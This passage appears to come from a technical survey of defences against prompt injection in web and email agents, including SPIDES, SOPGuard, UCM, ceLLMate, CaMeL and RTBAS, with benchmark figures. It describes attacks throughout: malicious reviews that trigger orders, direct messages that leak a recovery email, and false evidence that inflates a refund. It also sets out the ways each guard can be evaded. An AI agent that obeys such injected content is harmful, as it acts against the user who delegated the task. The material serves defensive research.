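Brave's demonstration against Comet, which Vardanyan describes, relied on text the user could not see, and the Cognitive Firewall's page scanner looks for such text. But the malicious earphone review is visible, so removing all the invisible text from the page would not remove it.

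Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, tested an agent that works from screenshots and so sees roughly what a person would. The attacks were in the visible description of an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. About 17% of them succeeded when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence.

A guarantee requires knowing who wrote the text on the page. Whether the text is visible affects whether the user could have noticed it, but that matters little once she has asked an agent to read the page for her.

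### Why the origin is too coarse a label

Browsers already record where content comes from. A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as https), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read another origin's data.

An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it learned into another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five agents and found that all of them did this when a page contained an attack. It also happened without an attack when a page on one site displayed a page from another inside a frame. When the user asked the agent to type a summary of everything into a text box, the agent they tested copied the framed data in every run. It never did so when it visited the two pages one after the other without an attack.

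The SOPGuard defence records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard checks whether the text draws on data from another origin and, if so, asks the user. This stopped every violation in the paper's benchmark, and the agent took only about 2% to 6% longer on its tasks.

The difficult step is working out where the typed text came from. Assuming that it draws on everything the agent has read would cause too many false alarms, so SOPGuard has the agent's own model identify which earlier data it used. The two stronger models did this well in tests with several sources. But during an attack the model may already have read the attacker's text, which can steer its answer. The benchmark also counts a violation only if the typed text exactly matches the data the attacker wanted, so it would miss a leak the model had reworded.

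Even a perfect version of SOPGuard would not protect the earphone buyer, because the review, her saved card and the checkout all share one origin, and placing an order there moves no data to another site.

Zverev and colleagues give two cases in which the origin is the wrong thing to check. In the first, a malicious direct message on a social network led the agent to publish the user's private recovery email in her public profile. The message and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. In the second, the user wanted to check an advertised discount against the price on a shopping search engine. The agent had to carry only the product's name from one site to the other, but SOPGuard asked for approval in every run.

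### How SPIDES labels and hides content

SPIDES labels individual DOM elements. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and those operators annotate their pages with two kinds of label. One records whether the operator can vouch for the content, and the other lists the sites that may read it. An unlabelled element inherits the labels of the nearest labelled element that contains it, or counts as trusted and public if there is none. Everything from a site not on the list counts as untrusted and public, whatever labels its operator provides.

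Like FIDES, SPIDES also labels the conversation. Let I_ctx be the conversation's integrity and R_ctx its set of permitted readers. SPIDES hides a piece of text with label (I, R) behind a variable if

(I_ctx = T and I = U) or R_ctx ⊈ R

In other words, it hides any text that would make the conversation less trusted or reduce the number of parties who may read it.

On the earphone page, this hides both the review and the card number. As in FIDES, the agent can ask a quarantined model to compare the hidden reviews, or inspect a variable itself. Inspecting the card number shortens the conversation's list of permitted readers, but this limits where the agent can send data only once something untrusted has also influenced it. If the agent inspects the review, SPIDES has to ask the user before any later click in the shop.

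### What a click can do

A guard also has to determine what the agent's actions do, and a click has no fixed effect. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click tool can open an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Blocking other tools doesn't help much. When they barred an agent from navigating directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

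ceLLMate waits for the web request that a click produces and looks up its meaning in the operator's map. SPIDES decides before the click, using the site that the click targets.

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the page | Nothing |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site | No untrusted data has influenced the action |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on any other site | No untrusted data has influenced the action, or the site may read all the data involved |
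| Typing or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | No untrusted data has influenced the action, or the site may read all the data involved |
| Running arbitrary code | Always blocked |

If an action other than running code fails its rule, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

The rule for trusted sites is strict because the user may be logged in there, and SPIDES assumes any click could use her account. Zverev and colleagues considered tracking whether she is logged in, but found that shared cookies and single sign-on make this difficult. The looser rule for other sites assumes she has no account on any of them. It also assumes trusted sites can detect forged requests, since otherwise a click on a hostile page might place an order at the shop.

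Another assumption is that no website does anything consequential before the user submits a form, but many web applications save text as the user types. In the recovery email case, SPIDES would have let the agent type the address into the profile, because the address and the profile belong to the same site, and it blocked the leak only at the "Save changes" button. On a site that saves automatically, the same rules would have allowed the leak.

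Private data can also leak through an ordinary mistake. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data to any site, including one it chose by accident.

### The test on 28 websites

To test this, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked mock websites with 470 pages, in which every element has a correct label. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks, half meant to cause unauthorised actions and half to leak information.

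In 50 of the 56 attacks, as soon as the attacker's text reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice of action with a sequence that carried out the attacker's goal. This is a much harder test than waiting to see whether the text persuades a model. The other six attacks contained false data instead of instructions, and the models chose their own responses.

The table gives the range across five models. Some of the figures are derived from the paper's results for each type of attack and task.

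| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5%–95.7% | 58.2%–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2%–73.2% | 58.2%–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6%–6.8% | 42.9%–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1%–86.1% |

SPIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent with two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. This was partly because Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes refused to process attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES had hidden these from the main model.

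UCM (Untrusted Content Masking), designed by Nikolić and colleagues, also hides untrusted elements, but it lets a quarantined model answer the agent's questions about them with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. It stopped all 50 instruction attacks. All its failures came from the six attacks that used false data, which had success rates of 43% to 63%. A false yes or no can still lead the agent to do the wrong thing, as with the short answers that FIDES can allow.

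The 0% for SPIDES depends partly on a simulated user who refused every approval request that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. For the attacks with false data, another language model decided whether the attacker had influenced the request. A real user who approved a request that an attacker had influenced would let that attack through.

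UCM was also at a disadvantage in the comparison of completed tasks. Its original design lets the quarantined model return free text if the user approves it, and in Nikolić and colleagues' own tests on GitLab this restored all the utility lost to masking. Zverev and colleagues tested UCM without that option, but approved every request from SPIDES on the ordinary tasks. They also tested a modified UCM whose quarantined model could write free text that stayed hidden from the agent. This version stopped all 56 attacks without asking for any approvals, but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

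### What happens when labels are missing

MicroNet has perfect labels, but real sites would have to add their own. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to mark all the untrusted content on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, which is not much work for an operator. They also cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, so labelling a fairly small number of sites would cover much of what people do online.

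A bigger problem is that by default SPIDES treats any element an operator forgets to label on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the shop adds a section for customers' questions and nobody labels it, SPIDES will show strangers' text to the model as if the shop had written it. A safer default would treat unlabelled elements as untrusted, but the agent would then need far more approvals on any site with incomplete labels.

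SPIDES can protect a user in a shop only if the shop's operator labels its pages. Without labels, neither of the user's settings is safe. If she puts the shop on her list, SPIDES treats its reviews as trusted, so a malicious one can reach the model and cause an order. If she leaves it off, SPIDES hides the reviews at first, but the agent will probably have to inspect the page to do its job. The looser rule for unlisted sites then lets the agent place the order, even though she has an account there.

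Deciding what to label can also be hard. On a marketplace, sellers write the product descriptions, and the operator may not be able to vouch for them. If the operator labels them untrusted, the agent has to work with much of the page hidden. The labels also become unreliable if an attacker can run code in the page, for example through a compromised script that the site loads from another company.

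Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply missing labels. To keep attackers from influencing the result, they removed the text from the page and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the page's structure, including tags, class names and the length of each piece of text. They compared the model's labels with their own. The percentages they report for missed elements are shares of all the groups that either they or the model marked as untrusted. The miss rates are higher when calculated as shares of only the groups that really were untrusted.

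| Website | Untrusted groups of elements that the model missed |
| --- | --- |
| Reddit | 0% |
| Booking.com | 6.9% |
| GitLab | 10.5% |

This is impressive for a model that cannot read the text, but a guarantee holds only if every group is labelled correctly. If a site had 20 such groups and the model had an independent 7% chance of mislabelling each one, it would get all 20 right only about a quarter of the time.

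The attacker cannot steer the labelling model, but that also gives little protection, because an attacker can choose where on a website to post. Anyone who finds a kind of comment that the model missed can put every attack there, so the worst-case error matters again.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one labelling error by marking the GitLab issue description as trusted. About 6% of attacks then succeeded, compared with 17% without a defence and 8% with a warning in the prompt. They suggest the rate stayed low because the agent's instructions still included a warning about malicious content. So the result depends on how cautiously the model behaved and how strong those particular attacks were. They assume that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text, and under that assumption one wrong label removes the guarantee.

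### What each defence needs from the page

The four browser defences need different things from a website and leave different gaps.

| Defence | What has to be right | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ceLLMate | The map from web requests to actions, and any values that the guard reads from the page | Harmful uses of permitted requests |
| SOPGuard | The model's account of which sites its text draws on | Harm within a single site, including unwanted orders |
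| UCM | The untrusted label on everything that strangers can write | Leaks of private data, and harm from false answers about hidden content |
| SPIDES | Both kinds of label, the user's list of sites, and the assumption that sites act only on submission | Leaks to the wrong recipient within a site, if no restricted click is needed |

SOPGuard is the easiest to deploy, since websites do not have to change anything, but it protects against the least. ceLLMate's maps take more work. Meng and colleagues mapped 51 of GitLab's functions by hand, while GitLab documents roughly 190. Where a map is incomplete or wrong, the user is no worse off than she is today, as they say, but the guarantee does not hold.

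Some of these defences could work together. SPIDES tracks whether a malicious review influenced a permitted order, which ceLLMate does not do. SPIDES has no spending limit, so if the user approves the order click, ceLLMate could still check the total.

### Agents that use screenshots

SPIDES works only with text snapshots. A screenshot has no elements for software to label, so an agent that works from images needs another way to separate the shop's text from the reviews.

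UCM edits the page before the browser draws it. A script covers each untrusted element with a box that shows only an identifier, and it watches for new elements to cover. The agent then works from an ordinary screenshot with parts blanked out. For the guarantee to hold, the script has to cover every new element before the next screenshot. The agent can also click a covered link without seeing where it leads, so the linked page has to meet the same conditions.

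In Nikolić and colleagues' own tests on ten mock websites, agents with masking completed as many tasks as undefended agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because there was less on the screen to distract the agent.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster and co-authors, takes a different approach, applying CaMeL's method to agents that operate a screen. The planner commits to a complete plan before it sees anything, with branches for what the agent might find. Nikolić and colleagues explain that the planner must not see the screen because nothing there separates trusted from untrusted content. An attacker therefore cannot add steps to the plan. But the agent still has to look at the screen to choose a branch, and Meng and colleagues report that an attacker who changes what appears there can send it down the wrong one, even though the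 planner approved every step in advance.

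## Tasks in which untrusted content must decide the action

Some requests unavoidably let an attacker choose which branch the agent takes, because the user wants the choice to depend on outside content. An example is "If this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." The sender decides whether the email asks for a meeting, so the sender has to be able to influence the calendar.

If the observer sees the calendar, noninterference rules out the task. Any agent that performs it needs a component that reads the email and returns a classification. A quarantined model can do this without tools, but the attacker may have written its input, so a guarantee must hold even if the attacker chooses the classification.

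### What a bounded answer guarantees

Let A be the set of answers that the surrounding code accepts. Let h(u, x) be the harm that an email x can cause when the user makes request u, and H(u, a) the harm that follows if the code receives answer a. If the answer is the only way the email can affect the agent's actions, then

h(u, x) ≤ max H(u, a), taken over every a in A

No email can do more harm than the worst answer on the list, even if the quarantined model is always wrong. A developer can check this limit by going through the list. How much protection the limit gives depends on what the list contains.

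| What the model returns | What the code does | The worst an attacker can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Adds a tentative entry with a fixed title and a link to the email | Add an unwanted entry |
| One of 20 free slots, or "none" | Books that slot | Block the slot of their choice |
| Free text | Copies the text into the entry | Mislead anyone who reads the entry later, including the agent |

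In the first two rows, the attacker gains little more than a genuine meeting request would have achieved. In the third, the attacker's possible gain has no useful bound, because if the agent treats the calendar as trusted the next day, the attacker's text can reach the planner that the quarantined model was supposed to protect.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) extends Willison's exception for fixed categories to other restricted answer types, which the developer picks for each application.

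A restricted type, such as a number, can still allow serious harm. An agent that pays whatever amount it finds in an email could empty the account, so the code also has to limit the range. If one model call reads thirty emails together, a single malicious email can change all thirty answers. With a separate call for each email, it can change only its own answer.

Short answers can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent whose quarantined model can see the user's private notes as well as the email. The agent sends one of two fixed replies, depending on the model's answer. Both replies are public text, so they pass a check on the labels of their contents. But the attacker can make the answer depend on the notes, so the choice of reply reveals one bit about them. Showing the quarantined model only the email would prevent this.

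### Attacks that alter the task without replacing it

An answer can be false even when the allowed answers are limited. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that change the outcome of the user's task while the agent still carries it out. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but false claims in the buyer's evidence can lead the agent to refund $1,074.99, using the same tool it would have used for the correct amount.

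The benchmark counts content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The recipe page's choice of payment card is therefore an injection, although Siu and colleagues' definition allowed it. A lie about something the source is entitled to decide counts as misinformation, which the benchmark leaves out.

The benchmark has 90 cases from office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes, with 1,433 attacks. The figures below are averages over five models.

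| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, content filter only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped, because the harmful call used a tool the task needed and a value the agent had to look up. When Zhang and colleagues traced runs with two of the models, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls.

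DRIFT's filter did better, but mainly against content that tried to change the agent's objective, which succeeded 2.4% of the time. False claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time, presumably because they look like ordinary data. CaMeL required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, which is the right kind of rule for these attacks. But the agent completed so few tasks with CaMeL that its low attack success rate is hard to interpret.

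These results probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some attacks to evade a separate detector, but they did not optimise any against the defences in the table.

In another respect, the cases are easier than the meeting request, because in each one the user's request fixes the disputed decision or names a record or procedure that settles it. A better design could take the refund amount from the order record and ignore any amount in the buyer's evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach, in which software accepts each consequential argument only from a source authorised to set it. But when an email asks for a meeting, no other record can confirm what the sender wants.

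### How many approvals these designs request

If no trusted source has the answer, the system can ask the user to endorse the content or approve the action. In the classical integrity model that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, untrusted data can legitimately gain authority only through endorsement from a trusted channel.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals four designs needed on AgentDojo without an attack. The totals below include only the tasks each agent completed.

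| Agent's model | Approve every consequential action | Labels only | FIDES | Prudentia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

FIDES's low total with GPT-4o is misleading because that agent completed only 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for the agent with labels only. Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is more impressive, because it completed 80.0% of the tasks and asked roughly one question for every eleven it completed. With GPT-4o, however, the extra planning made Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much as the agent with labels only.

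Prudentia's model can either request endorsement before reading untrusted content or read it without endorsement and accept the restrictions. Code determines when an action needs approval, so an injection cannot bypass the approval request. Kolluri and colleagues did not offer a similar blanket permission to disclose private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. They warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate what the user sees in the request, and leave the design of a safe interface to future work.

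### What RTBAS does with a model's judgement

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to reduce the number of questions the user must answer. Before each step, a screener reads the conversation and picks out the parts that the next action depends on. The software combines the labels of those parts and hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. The agent then chooses an action based on what is left. If the combined label breaks the policy for that action, the system asks the user.

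The screener has two versions, a language model and a small neural network that works from attention scores. Zhong and colleagues argue that neither can compromise security by making a mistake. If the screener wrongly leaves out a malicious email, the software hides that email from the agent. If the screener includes too much, the user gets an unnecessary question.

This is a good way to use a judge that an attacker can steer, because the judge only chooses among a few labels. The attacker may still be able to influence what is withheld from the agent. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay an invoice unless the supplier has cancelled it. An attacker who gets the screener to leave out the cancellation could cause a payment, even though the agent saw nothing untrusted when it decided to pay.

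On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one test case, the injection was in text labelled as trusted, so the software did not track it. The paper's headline figure of a 2% utility loss is for runs under attack. Without an attack, the loss was 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based screener. The language-model screener also roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

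Performance fell most on the Slack tasks, of which the agent completed only 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the other. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds, which Zhong and colleagues call "inherently unsafe" without the user's confirmation. Their test did not simulate confirmations and skipped the calls that broke the policy. If a user had approved the legitimate calls, the agent would probably have completed some of the tasks it failed.

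The RTBAS paper also tests whether the system asks the user for confirmation at the right time, using 37 tasks that involve private data. With the language model, RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 3 tasks, compared with 11 for a system that asks about every call. RTBAS failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

An approval can cover every call to a tool or only one exact call, and Dongol's examples show why the difference matters. He calls an agent relatively secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also learn from the same agent with a model that never obeys untrusted text.

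In the first example, Alice approves a reply, and her approval lets the agent use the sending tool once, with any arguments. An injection can make the agent first use this approval to send her private data to the attacker. The guard then blocks the reply she wanted to send.

In the second, the approval covers only the exact reply. Dongol proves, using a proof checker, that the system then sends every approved reply and nothing else. The proof assumes that injections can only trigger the sending tool and that the model does not obey them forever. A small leak remains if the attacker can time the messages, because an injected message goes out early only when it is identical to the approved reply. Its timing therefore reveals whether the private data matches that reply.

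For the calendar task, approving the tool would let the agent add any event, while approving the call would allow only one event with a specific time, title and guest list. An "always allow" button is even broader than approving a tool once, because the permission does not expire. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such buttons reduce fatigue by silently widening what the system trusts.

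Dongol treats the exact reply Alice approves as a trusted input. The proof guarantees that the text she approves is the text sent, but if a model drafted it after reading the attacker's email, she still has to notice anything the attacker got into the draft.

### Disclosures that the user did not authorise

Dongol's closest example to the calendar task is an agent that Alice allows to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who does not ask for a meeting still gets the agent to send the calendar. This counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request. But Dongol points out that the agent has gone beyond what Alice allowed, because she authorised it to send the calendar only in reply to meeting requests.

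Both judgements are reasonable. Her rule already made the calendar available to anyone willing to pretend, so the injection made it only slightly less secret. But she may care why people receive it. The verdict also applies only to that particular injection. If the agent can also see a password reset code and a different injection adds the code to the reply, that is a leak by Dongol's definition, because no genuine request would have revealed the code.

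His definition covers leaks but not attacks that make the agent act without revealing anything, so it doesn't determine whether an unwanted calendar entry is acceptable.

### How well people judge what they approve

Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, which is a bad sign for any design that relies on approval. A false meeting request may look exactly like a real one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

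Reports from users suggest two reasons why approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that 105 involved problems with user review. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead automatically, in some cases because users had switched off approval requests rather than answer hundreds per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

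Asking the user less often should help with the first problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut the number of questions in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox helps only with actions whose effects stay inside it, and a calendar entry or a payment has to take effect outside.

The timing of the user's approval also matters. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which users trusted plausible plans too readily, and concludes that people should check the irreversible step instead of the routine ones. This is a reason not to rely on endorsement alone, because the user endorses an email before the agent has worked out what to do with it.

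Organisations can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends slipping in proposals that contain a material error, which software blocks if the reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is more autonomous than the organisation's policy describes.

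### Confine the judgement, or leave the task to a person

Xiang and colleagues argue that some security decisions need a learned model, and that designers should confine it. They add that confining the model would give researchers a more tractable problem than making it robust to any text on any task.

They would send ambiguous cases to the user, since even a perfect model cannot determine, for example, which emails she considers "urgent". They consider ambiguity a more basic reason to ask her than high risk.

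The other conclusion is that nobody should automate these tasks when the stakes are high. Zhong and colleagues come close to this when they call acting on a website's content inherently unsafe, although they would allow it with confirmation. The evidence on approvals suggests that confirmation is a weak safeguard for a large payment. But a person who does the task herself can also be deceived. Xiang and colleagues note that people often follow troubleshooting instructions from the internet without checking them.

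The designer can use the bound on answers to choose between the two. If the user could tolerate every answer on the list, the agent can act on the model's choice, even if an attacker could easily influence it. If any answer would be disastrous, the designer should remove it from the list or have a trusted source make that decision.

For example, an agent that pays bills from email could let a quarantined model choose among companies the user has paid before, while code caps the monthly total. A false bill could then cause an early or duplicate payment to a company the user knows, but the user would have a fair chance of recovering the money. A bill from a new company would not match the list, and the agent should leave it for the user to check and pay.
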